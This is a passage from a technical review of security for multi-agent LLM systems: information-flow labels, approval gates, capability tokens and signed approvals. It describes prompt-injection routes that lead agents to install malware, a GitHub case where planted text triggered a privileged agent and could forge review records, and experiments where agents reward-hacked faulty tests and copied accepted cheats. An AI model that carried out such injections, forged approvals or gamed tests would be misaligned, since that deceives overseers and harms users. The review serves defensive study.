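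In 1,320 test runs with APPA's protections on, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. When the researchers used permissive policies instead, the attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of runs on the office benchmark. APPA far outperformed two versions of FIDES on that benchmark, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote both the benchmark and the FIDES policies. Many of the tasks depended on conditions that the FIDES policies didn't cover, such as the order of steps or an exact recipient.

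### Fewer interruptions

Some tasks require acting on untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to add any meetings proposed in her email to her calendar, strangers' text has to influence the calendar. Most designs require a person to approve such actions, but people may stop reading the requests.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the user approvals labels make unnecessary should count in their favor. Many products ask the user to approve every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels has to ask only if an action would break a policy. The paper's agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and also gives the planner the policies so that it can look for a plan that complies with them. The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

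| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, a person approves every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| One label for the whole prompt | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data rather than approve actions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a list of ten tasks. Reading the email lowers the agent's label, so it would have to ask for approval ten times. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten tasks without asking again.

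This saves a lot of clicking, but it also brings back the problem that labels were meant to solve. The user approves the whole email, and her approval covers everything in it. If the email lists nine harmless tasks and a transfer to a thief, she has to notice the transfer when she reads the list, because she won't be asked about it separately later. The test couldn't measure this danger because it counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that people approve correctly.

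Kolluri and colleagues are more cautious with secrets. They don't let the user release a secret document for general use, because whether it should be shared depends on the situation, and approving each action accounts for that better. The same argument applies to endorsing an email that leads to payments. A sensible compromise would be to endorse whole documents for actions that are easy to undo, such as creating calendar entries, and to approve payments one at a time.

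APPA takes a middle course, in which an approval applies to one exact call and leaves the labels unchanged, so it can't unlock anything else. When the gate refuses a call, it also gives the agent suggestions for making the call acceptable, such as completing a missing earlier step or using a separate branch for reading. Without these suggestions, the share of office tasks completed with one of the models fell from 88% to 35%, so much of the drop in task completion under strict labels may come from agents failing to find an acceptable next step after a refusal.

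### Misleading text and revealing decisions

Labels control what an agent does, but people also act on what it writes. An email can make the second model produce a false or empty summary without breaking any policy, and CaMeL's stated goals explicitly exclude preventing this. A company could require high labels for text as well, but its agents could then no longer summarise outside email. Showing the label to the reader is more practical. Kolluri and colleagues recommend that approval requests display where the data came from. A manager who reads that a claim is in order should also see that this conclusion rests only on the employee's email and upload.

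An agent's decisions can also reveal secrets that it never copies. For example, its choice of web page can give away a diagnosis. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't stop such leaks. To stop them all, it would more or less have to ban, once the agent had read a secret, any tool call that outsiders can observe.

CaMeL tries to stop these leaks, but Garby and colleagues found two gaps. First, its interpreter raised a variable's label only if the program changed the variable. If a secret decided whether the change happened, an unchanged variable could reveal the secret while still labelled public. The fix is to stop any program that tries to change public data because of a secret. Second, the code that restarts failed programs ran outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocks a program can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker with unlimited restarts could extract all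 of it. Randori avoids this by doing its planner's trial runs on made-up data, so that failures can't reveal anything real.

Refusals leak information in other systems too. Chinaei describes an agent that tries to read a protected salary record. The gate refuses, but the agent has learned that the record exists and can mention it in a later message. ARM therefore links each refusal to the next call and refuses that call as well. Chinaei accepts that this will sometimes block harmless calls. Read literally, the rule could block every call after the first refusal, because each refusal would lead to another.

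Some leakage is unavoidable in the expense system. If the company pays small claims automatically and keeps the limit secret, an employee can find the limit by submitting claims of different sizes and seeing which ones are paid immediately. Labels can't hide this from him, because he is entitled to know whether the company has paid him. The company can only restrict how many claims he may submit, or choose a limit that does little harm if he discovers it.

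## Requests and approvals that arrive through another agent

An integrity label survives rewriting because a program carries it alongside the text. Without labels, the receiving agent knows only what the sender told it about a claim's origin. Much can get lost, because a language model rewrites what it passes on. The email tool delivers the employee's message word for word, so the office agent can see who wrote it and how sure he sounded. But the office agent summarises the claim in its own words when forwarding it.

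Suppose the employee mentions his manager in the email. The claim might then change like this.

| Message | Wording | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's email | "I believe my manager approved this last week." | Nothing yet |
| Office agent to checking agent | "The email says the manager approved it." | The employee's doubt |
| Checking agent's reply | "Within the rules, manager's approval noted." | The fact that only the email mentions an approval |
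| Office agent's proposal to the monitor | "Approved train ticket, pay 100 dollars." | Who approved it |

Each sentence is a passable summary of the one before, but an employee's vague recollection has become a fact stated by a recognised part of the system. The result is the same whether the employee misremembered or lied. Jøsang's rule that Bob should pass on Claire's recommendation unaltered would prevent this, but people use language models largely for summarising. A company could instead have a program copy the sender and the exact sentence from the email into a separate field of every message about the claim, so that keeping them doesn't depend on a model including them in its summary.

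### Requests from other agents

Requests can change in the same way. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, tried to make agents install malware on the computers they ran on. The agents could run any command an ordinary user could. The researchers put the malicious command in a message to the agent, hid it in a document that the agent retrieved to answer an ordinary question, or sent it through a second agent. In the last case, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to another, which had the tool to run it.

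The table shows the share of models that ran the malware. The rates differ a good deal between two versions of the paper.

| Route | Earlier version, 17 models | Current version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 82.4% | 100% |

The current version tests each model with six prompts, running each up to three times, and counts the model as vulnerable if even one attempt succeeds. The 100% therefore means that at least one attempt succeeded against every model. However, the most effective prompt sent through another agent also had a higher success rate (100%) than the most effective prompt placed in a document (77.8%).

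Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models resisted at least one of the first two routes but ran the command when another agent sent it. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety standards to other agents than to people. This may be true, but the experiment changed more than the sender. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out instructions. The first agent also passed on only the command, without the urgent, manipulative language that surrounded it in the document. A model might refuse a suspicious message and run a plain command without having any special trust in other agents. A fairer comparison would send the same plain command from a user to an agent with the same job.

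A smaller test with three of the models shows that rewriting can also stop an attack. The researchers replaced the general command tool with one that only checks whether another computer is reachable. Malicious commands attached to the computer's address still worked when they came directly or from a document, but failed through a second agent, because it took only the address from the message. When the tool was a file-search program that can also start other programs, the attack through a second agent worked again. The company can't count on a model to drop the malicious part of a message, but it can control what the tool is able to do.

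The 18 models date from November 2024 to July 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, which resist injection far better. The case for limiting the receiving agent's tools doesn't depend on the rates.

### An agent with a collaborator's account

Google develops its Agent Development Kit for Python, software for building agents, in a public GitHub repository where anyone can propose changes. In 2026, Google used agents to help with this work. One agent sorted incoming proposals by reading them, adding labels and posting comments. More powerful agents reviewed code or followed other instructions, but only when someone with special rights in the repository, such as a collaborator, asked them to in a comment.

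*I'll Just Call You*, a report by the firm Pillar Security (Lisichkin, 2026), describes how a stranger could get around this restriction. The sorting agent posted its comments through an account with collaborator status. Text planted in a proposal could make the agent write a comment that started a more powerful agent with the stranger's instructions. The comment passed the system's check because a collaborator's account had posted it, even though its text came from someone with no rights in the repository.

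The powerful agent had a credential that let it edit other people's comments and approve changes. An attacker could have used that credential to fake a complete review of a malicious change, with a collaborator appearing to ask for a check and the agent appearing to find no problems. A maintainer who later read the record would have seen what looked like two independent approvals, both written by the attacker.

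Lisichkin demonstrated the attack in a copy of Google's set-up, although others had already injected text into the sorting agent in the real repository. Google made the repository more secure but paid no reward, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change. That reasoning is fair for this repository, but it made the maintainer the last safeguard, and the attacker could edit the record the maintainer would read.

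Days after the discovery, Google added two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed problems that the public reported, and the other wrote fixes when a trusted person asked for them. As before, the first could post the request that started the second, which had access to more powerful credentials. Lisichkin reported this on 5 June. Google had removed the affected automation by 2 July and confirmed the fix on 21 July. It also pointed to an internal review that any code must pass before reaching the product.

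To prevent such failures, Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow rights, instead of an account made for a person. No agent should be able to start a more privileged one unless the request passes a check that injected text can't satisfy. A simple check would be to ignore commands from any account that an agent can post from. A person would then have to start every privileged run, which reduces automation, but the original restriction was worth having only because it relied on a person's judgement.

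The kit had a different flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) rates as critical. A developer can require confirmation before an agent runs certain tools, but the kit did not check that a confirmation's details matched the call that had asked for it, or that the tool belonged to the agent. Anyone able to insert events into the session's history could therefore forge a confirmation and run tools without permission. Google fixed this in version 2.5.0. Together with the repository comment, which came from the wrong person, this flaw shows that an approval has to be tied to both the person giving it and the action being approved.

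### A forged approval in a pipeline

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a false approval gets when there is a gate at the end of the chain. The system had a supervisor (an ordinary program that passed tasks along in a fixed order), a researcher agent that retrieved documents, a validator agent that approved or rejected each task, and an executor that acted on a database of email records. Both agents used Google's open model Gemma 4. The team ran each of 60 tasks three times, and 24 of the tasks were unsafe.

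The first attack replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything. In the second, the researcher agent retrieved a document claiming that someone had already approved the task, and the validator read the resulting summary without learning where the claim came from. When switched on, the gate required a signed approval for the specific task and separately checked the action against a list of permitted actions. In another test, an extra model call deleted claims of prior approval from the summary before the validator read it.

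| Attack | Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | None | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | Gate | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | None | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | Gate | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval in a document | Gate and deletion of approval claims | 0% | 7.4% |

The 100% in the first row was certain in advance because the replacement approved everything without consulting a model. It shows what happens if a validator fails completely, but not how often a real one would. The gate's success also depends on its list. In the main tests, the list matched the correct answers for the 60 tasks. A second list written without those answers did equally well, but the same team wrote both. A company with thousands of kinds of action would find it harder to write a good list.

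The validator never accepted the forged approval, but it became so cautious that it blocked about half of the legitimate tasks. The gate can't have caused this, since it acts only after the validator has approved something. An attacker could therefore disrupt a company's work by planting forged approvals, even if the validator rejects every one.

Deleting the claims solved most of this problem, but the validator then approved 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%). The gate stopped all three. Safin and colleagues suggest that the validator had previously rejected tasks out of general suspicion and now had to judge them on their merits, which it sometimes did badly. So its perfect record against the forged approval did not show good judgement.

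The forgery was also easy to spot because it included a confidence score and a statement about its origin. The model that deleted such claims caught 97.2% of them. A casual remark that the manager had agreed might be much harder to notice, and a validator might believe it. The researchers did not test such remarks, and they used only one model.

In one test, the attacker had stolen the key for signing approvals. The signature then gave no protection, and the list of permitted actions prevented all the harm. A valid signature shows who approved something, but not whether they were entitled to approve it.

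### Acceptance as a form of vouching

An agent can also pick up an approval that nobody addressed to it. Teams of agents often keep a shared record of finished work, and other agents may model their own work on anything the record marks as accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

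Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass. In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' code. A program marked that code as accepted if it passed all the visible tests.

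Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Seeing the cheat had a smaller effect than the jump from 7% to 94% suggests, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When single agents were given that instruction alone, 44% cheated. The following figures, all for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, come from several of the experiments.

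| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A sentence explaining how acceptance worked, and no cheat | 44% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| A cheat with no label and no explanation of acceptance | 64% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |

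The label "accepted" correctly indicated that the code had passed the visible tests, but many agents mistook it for approval of the cheat. In their written reasoning, they often cited the acceptance as a reason to copy. They were relying on the labeling program for a judgment it had never made, much as an agent does when it treats files as approved because they are on the document-sharing site.

Other agents' opinions had less influence than the label. When the cheating agent recommended its method in the team chat, about as many agents cheated as without the recommendation (53 and 54 of 84). A warning from an honest agent reduced this to 18. But when the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when there was no label. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests and getting warnings to the team before marking work as accepted.

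Acceptance explains only part of the copying. An unlabelled cheat still led 64% of agents to cheat, perhaps because it showed them how to pass a test that all correct code failed. Agents may copy an example that works even if nobody has approved it, which would help explain why rejection gave limited protection. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the record, where other agents could read them. Removing them might stop the copying, though Vaid did not test this.

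The networks provide even less evidence about acceptance, because no work in them carried a label. In 12 networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. The rest could see the code of six neighbours. Among those with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of this gap could come from the problems rather than copying, since a problem that makes cheating tempting for an agent also makes it tempting for its neighbours. A third of the agents worked on a second problem, and none of them cheated, although their networks also contained a planted cheater.

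Models also differ in how they respond to accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one experiment can't establish which company's models are more reliable. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and about 80% of the agents used the same model. The experiments don't show whether an accepted expense claim would lead an agent to approve a similar false one.

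Something similar happened outside Vaid's experiments, among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a way to change what a theorem's symbols meant, so that an unproven statement became trivially true while its wording stayed the same. The checking program accepted these fake proofs, and the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents that searched the library for good techniques found the fakes, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

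In such cases it is hard to tell how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board. They probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so other agents' messages may only have helped them justify what they were doing. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem when they assign the same task to different agents and change only what the record shows.

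### Rules that the model has to apply

Developers also give their models rules about whom to obey. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. It names three parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (companies or individuals who build products with Claude) and users. Claude should treat instructions in anything else that enters the conversation, including documents and tool results, as information rather than commands.

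The constitution also applies these roles to groups of agents. When one Claude model directs others, it acts as their operator or user, and they should weigh its instructions accordingly. It treats their answers as inputs and is not bound by any instructions in them. Claude doesn't have to follow instructions from agents that are not in charge of it, and may treat those agents with suspicion if they show ill intent.

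Under these rules, an approval relayed by an agent that has no authority to give it is only a report that somebody approved. If the checking agent writes "manager's approval noted", the office agent still has to find out whether the manager approved anything. The constitution has a similar rule for claimed authority in a user's message. If part of the message claims to come from the operator and Claude can't verify this, Claude should be wary of trusting that part more than it would trust the user. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more caution, since it would usually accept such a request from the user anyway.

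The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, took much the same approach. Tool outputs had no authority by default, and the model was to treat any instructions in them as information. A developer or user could explicitly delegate authority to tool outputs, which is useful when, for example, a user wants an agent to follow the steps in a manual. But a developer who tells the office agent to do whatever the checking agent decides has delegated authority to everyone who can influence the checking agent.

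Rules like these are worth having because they give developers something definite to train and test for, and they cover situations for which nobody has written a gate. A model that follows them would ask the manager about the trip instead of paying just because another agent said "approved". The rules also settle whose commands count, which makes it clear who is at fault when an agent obeys a planted command.

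But the model can apply these rules only if it recognises where a passage came from, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge this partly by style. The rules also don't restore information that an earlier agent left out. If the office agent's proposal contains only the word "approved", a monitor that follows the constitution perfectly can treat this as a report, but it can't tell from the proposal that the report originated with the employee.

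Requests that pass down a chain raise a further difficulty, because the rules lower the authority of an agent's answers to the agent in charge but leave the agent in charge with its authority over the others. In Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment, the malicious command passed down the chain, from an agent that had read a poisoned document to one whose job was to obey that agent. A Claude model in the second position should still refuse a clearly harmful request, because the constitution doesn't require obedience in such cases. It has much less reason to refuse an ordinary-looking request, such as one to pay 100 dollars, from the agent that normally sends it payment requests.

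Anthropic acknowledges on the constitution's web page that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document intends. It also notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. A company that connects agents from several developers can't assume that they all follow the same rules, or that any given agent follows rules at all. For the expense claim, the company could have the payment program check for the manager's approval in a system where only managers can enter approvals. The word "approved" in the office agent's proposal would then have no effect on whether the money goes out.

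## Permissions that shrink as they are passed on

Even if the payment program looks up the manager's approval itself, the agents still need permission to request payments, and the office agent may have to share its permission with others. The kind of credential it passes on determines how much power they receive.

Most online services use secrets, such as API keys and login cookies, that give unconditional authority to anyone who holds them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) calls these pure bearer tokens. Suppose the office agent has a key that allows expense payments of up to 500 dollars to any account. If it shares the key with a payment agent that only has to settle one claim for 100 dollars, the payment agent can also pay up to 500 dollars to any account. So can the next agent in the chain, or an attacker who hijacks any of them.

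The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University defines a capability as an unforgeable token that refers to an object and grants only specific rights to it, such as reading or writing. Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term in 1966, and Hardy later proposed capabilities as a remedy for the confused deputy problem. A chain of agents also needs attenuation, meaning each holder can narrow the rights before passing them on but can never widen them.

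### A payment token in three steps

Birgisson and colleagues designed the macaroon, a token of this kind. It lists conditions, and the service that accepts it grants a request only if all of them hold. Suppose the office agent hands the train ticket claim to a payment agent, which uses a transfer agent to deal with the bank. The token might then narrow like this.

| Who receives the token | Conditions added | What the token now permits |
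|---|---|---|
| Office agent | Expense payments only, 500 dollars at most | Any expense payment of up to 500 dollars |
| Payment agent | Claim 27 only, 100 dollars at most, to the employee's payroll account | Payment of claim 27, up to 100 dollars, to that account |
| Transfer agent | Before 10:05 today | The same payment, before 10:05 |

A chain of codes stops the agents from removing conditions. The company's payment program has a secret key K and uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

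- s0 = HMAC(K, the token's serial number)
- s1 = HMAC(s0, first conditions)
- s2 = HMAC(s1, second conditions)
- s3 = HMAC(s2, third conditions)

Each agent receives the list of conditions but only the latest code. The payment agent can compute s3 from s2, but it can't recover s1, which it would need to remove the 100-dollar limit. Adding a condition that allows 1,000 dollars would have no effect, because the earlier limits still apply. When the transfer agent presents the token, the payment program recomputes the chain from K and refuses the request if the last code doesn't match. The agents can narrow the token without contacting the payment program.

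These conditions don't prevent every misuse. The transfer agent could pay claim 27 twice before 10:05 unless the payment program records which claims it has paid. A macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it within its limits. Birgisson and colleagues reduce this risk by making macaroons expire after a few seconds and restricting where requests can come from.

### Adapting the idea to agents

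Several designs from late 2026 apply attenuation to chains of agents. In *AgentCap* (2026), the verifier checks that the signature on every hand-over is valid, that each new token is narrower than the one before, and that no one has revoked any token in the chain. It never relies on a record that the chain was valid earlier. If the company cancels the office agent's token, the transfer agent's token stops working too.

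*DelegateGuard* (2026) also restricts the purpose of a permission. A new grant can't be broader than its parent in purpose, kinds of data, operations or destinations, and it must allow fewer further hand-overs. For example, an orchestrator may have permission to summarise confidential contracts and send the results to the user or to internal systems. It can let a formatting agent rework the text and send it to the user, but if it tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses to create the grant.

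Such rules don't determine how narrow a grant should be. The office agent could pass on its entire permission, apart from the number of hand-overs, without breaking any of them. *CAPMAS* (2026), which uses macaroons, tries to derive the smallest sufficient permission from the user's plain-language request. It describes doing this perfectly as intractable, because no finite list of permissions can capture everything people might ask for, so it searches for suitable restrictions instead.

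Even a narrow permission can become unsafe after the company has issued it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) therefore separates the upper limit on an agent's authority from what the agent may use now. If the company suspects that an attacker controls the office agent, it may want to restrict the transfer agent immediately, even though the transfer agent's token is still valid and suitably narrow.

### Prohibited combinations

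Muruaga's design limits what the agents in a chain can do in combination. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it must not perform (X). If the delegating agent has scope 1 and the receiving agent's role has scope 2, the receiving agent gets:

(R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)

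When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives only the permissions that appear in both agents' scopes, and it must follow the prohibitions in either. A program outside the agents computes these limits and records the actions of the whole chain, so two agents can't get around a ban on a combination of actions by each doing part of it.

Muruaga proves two theorems about this design. First, the set of resources an agent can affect never grows from one agent to the next, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it shrinks. Second, if every harmful outcome requires some pair of actions, and X contains at least one such pair for each outcome, then no sequence of permitted actions can produce a harmful outcome. The hard part is then writing a complete list of pairs. In one benchmark, a complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but with a single pair missing,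 39.9% succeeded.

Another test, on AgentDojo, assumed that the attacker already controlled the model. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of task and attack. Attempts to send data out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the controls, depending on the setting, and never succeeded with them. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attempts to destroy data, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to manipulate records. In separate runs, the controls reduced the share of completed tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could grant approvals, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

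The design does much less against a single harmful action. The first benchmark also contained 510 attacks aimed at direct harm, and 60.4% of them succeeded, because each needed only one action within the agent's scope. Getting the office agent to pay a forged expense claim is an attack of this kind. The company can't prohibit the agent from both reading email and making payments either, because its job requires both.

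Attacks that split their actions over two sessions also get through. Muruaga wrote the attacks meant to adapt to the design, so outside attackers have not yet tested it. There are also no data from real deployments, and nobody has checked the proofs by computer.

### A broker that assumes the model is hijacked

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ask whether a system remains safe when an attacker controls everything the model writes. They consider four threats:

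- Planted text makes an agent misuse authority that it legitimately holds, as a confused deputy.
- An attacker steals a credential and uses it from somewhere else.
- Planted text makes an agent acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- An attacker compromises a sub-agent that has more authority than it needs.

They examined the default settings of three agent-building frameworks and the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed the protocol's specification. The three frameworks had no built-in protection against any of the threats. None is presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add that protection themselves. The protocol partly protects against stolen credentials, because each token works with only one server, but it doesn't narrow permissions as agents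 pass them on.

Many operators don't implement even the existing protections. A survey by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without any authentication.

Their remedy is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each hand-over, it issues a new token that is narrower, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. It checks the token before every tool call. The broker blocked all four threats in the test scenarios and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which adds little delay.

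Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 random delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with a shared bearer credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The 1.5 figure depends on how small the simulated tasks were, so the more useful result is that the number of actions a sub-agent can perform through the broker stays the same as the system grows.

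The tests did not use a live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. A stolen token still works for an attacker who can impersonate the agent it belongs to.

Their claim to have blocked confused deputy attacks also needs qualifying. The broker confines a hijacked agent to its delegated task, but an agent with permission to pay claim 27 can still pay it if given a forged receipt.

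### Requirements that no mechanism meets

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviews 89 sources and proposes seven requirements. A system should:

1. trace every action to a person
2. state explicitly what that person delegated
3. narrow permissions at each hand-over
4. limit what agents can learn or do by combining permitted tools
5. end permissions when the task ends
6. check each call outside the model
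7. keep records that nobody can secretly alter

The review rates ten families of mechanisms against this list. Capabilities fully meet the third requirement within their own scope, but no family more than partly meets the fourth. Muruaga's prohibited combinations fill some of this gap, but they restrict types of action, while the review also raises concerns about what an agent can infer from several sources it is allowed to read. For example, an assistant with access to a calendar, location data and email could work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone.

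The review also examines three ways of building an agent system, none of which narrows permissions as they pass between agents. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for instance, a collaborating agent works under permissions granted to a role rather than a subset of what the user delegated.

In another example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and a sub-agent charges $847 to her card. Existing mechanisms can enforce a $1,500 spending limit, but they have no standard way to record how her request became permission to charge $847.

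These findings rest on the judgement of two of the review's authors, who rated a literature of mostly preprints. The review also proposes an architecture, which its authors have not built or tested. It distinguishes proof that someone's key signed an approval from proof that the person intended what followed, and argues that more cryptography can't provide the second. If a manager signs an approval for a business trip, her signature doesn't show whether she meant to cover a particular ticket, or whether the employee ever bought it.

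### Who can deliver, authorise and execute

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, also use a 100-dollar expense claim as their example, with a message that falsely describes it as approved. They separate three relations:

- **Communication:** which agents can deliver messages to which others.
- **Authorisation:** which groups of signers can jointly approve an action.
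- **Execution:** who can request the action from a tool, and whether the tool checks the approval first.

One agent may do all three, but its ability to forward an approval doesn't entitle it to sign one. Zhu and colleagues call a set of signed approvals a proof, π. Before a tool carries out an action x, it computes:

Verify_x(π) = 1 if Bind_x(π) and Fresh(π) hold and some group Q in 𝒬_x satisfies Q ⊆ S(π), and 0 otherwise

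Bind_x checks that the signatures cover this claim, action, object, version and scope, and Fresh checks the time limits. 𝒬_x contains every group of signers whose joint approval is enough. S(π) is the set of signers whose signatures are authentic, so two signatures from the same signer count as one.

The authority cut is the size of the smallest sufficient group:

κ(x) = min |Q| over all groups Q in 𝒬_x

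An attacker must control at least one signer to produce a valid proof of a false claim if a single signer is enough, and at least two if the company requires any two of three signers. This holds however many agents relay the claim.

This guarantee assumes that the signers control their credentials independently and that honest signers never sign unsupported false claims. The second assumption is doubtful when the signers are AI agents. Suppose the office agent and the checking agent were two of the company's three signers. The authority cut would be two, but the employee could mislead both agents with one email and get a valid proof without stealing a key. A second signer protects against such deception only if it has its own source of information, as the manager does about the trip.

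### What the models did with false approvals

In the experiments, an agent read a claim and could request a protected action such as a payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Each task had one version in which the claim was true and one in which it was false. Because the agent saw the same text in both, no model could tell them apart, and the experiments measured how much the models relied on what they read.

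Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, all now less capable than the best models. They excluded a model from an experiment if it failed that experiment's validity checks or did not complete the trial run.

| What the experiment varied | Tasks | Models that qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Route of a message with fixed final wording | 120 | All four |
| Route of a message that agents could rewrite | 30 | All four |
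| Signed or unsigned delegation | 24 | Claude, Nemotron |
| Information about the source | 60 | Claude, Nemotron, Llama |
| Signing policy and number of compromised signers | 120 | Claude, Nemotron |
| Too few or just enough compromised signers | 80 | Llama |
| Invalid proofs, with a gate at the tool | 48 | All four |
| Particular defects in proofs | 30 | All four |

A message's route made little difference when its final wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, which Zhu and colleagues defined as at least 10 percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. When agents could rewrite the message as they passed it on, 10 of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, but no effect recurred in three models. For example, one change of route reduced completed actions on false claims by 33.3 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and increased them by 6.7 with Llama.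 This suggests that rewriting matters more than the route, but the experiment varied both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

Authenticated delegation made models more willing to act. On false claims, it raised requests for the protected action by 33.3 to 41.7 points with Claude and by 33.3 to 37.5 points with Nemotron. Requests on true claims rose by about as much, as expected, since true and false claims had identical text. A company that adds signatures to its agents' messages may therefore pay more false claims unless something else checks them.

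The signed messages in that experiment contained both a verified identity and delegated authority, so either could have caused the increase. A later experiment tested a verified identity without the authority. Claude never requested the action and Llama nearly always did, with or without the identity. Nemotron's requests on false claims fell from 50% to zero with the verified identity, but they rose to 83.3% with irrelevant metadata, so its reaction to the identity is hard to interpret.

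Some models also requested actions that they had no valid approval for. On false claims with invalid proofs, Nemotron requested the action in 52.1% of trials and Llama in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The gate blocked all of these requests because it was an ordinary program that rejected every invalid proof, and no request could bypass it. Someone who counted only completed payments would therefore have concluded that Llama was as careful as Claude.

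Reuse of an out-of-date proof was the only proof defect that made at least three models much more cautious. A model can read an old date, but it can't tell whether a signature is valid if only the tool has the information to check it.

The gate offers no protection once the attacker controls enough signers. In the experiment with Llama, false claims never led to completed actions when the attacker had too few signers, but always did when he had just enough. In those cases the proof was valid, and the gate could not detect that the claim was false.

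The 100% figure doesn't show how often other models would act on such claims. Claude and Nemotron formatted their answers correctly in the trial run but failed checks on their behaviour, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge could exclude cautious models.

A stricter policy can also block legitimate claims, as Claude's results in the earlier experiment on signing policies show. With one required signer, whom the attacker controlled, Claude requested the action on 40% of false claims. With a two-of-three policy and two compromised signers, it did so on only 3.3%. But under the two-of-three policy it also acted on only 0.8% of true claims, so honest employees would hardly ever have got their money.

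All the tasks were synthetic. Zhu and colleagues also tried to test the three relations together, but they left that experiment out of their findings because the forwarding agents failed a format check. The results therefore don't show how often false approvals lead to payments in real systems.

### Evidence for the facts

A gate can stop the employee from borrowing the office agent's authority, but it can't stop his false statement from reaching every agent and signer in the chain. Something else has to check whether the statement is true.

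Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes that agents attach evidence to what they tell one another. A separate service that the agents can't control logs tool calls and people's approvals. If one agent tells another that a manager approved a refund, it attaches the log entry, and the receiver's software classifies the claim as proven, unproven or failed. The software never counts a claim as proven if the only evidence is the sending agent's report. It also checks what the manager approved, because an agent could label a call "refund-81-approved" when she had only allowed it to read a file.

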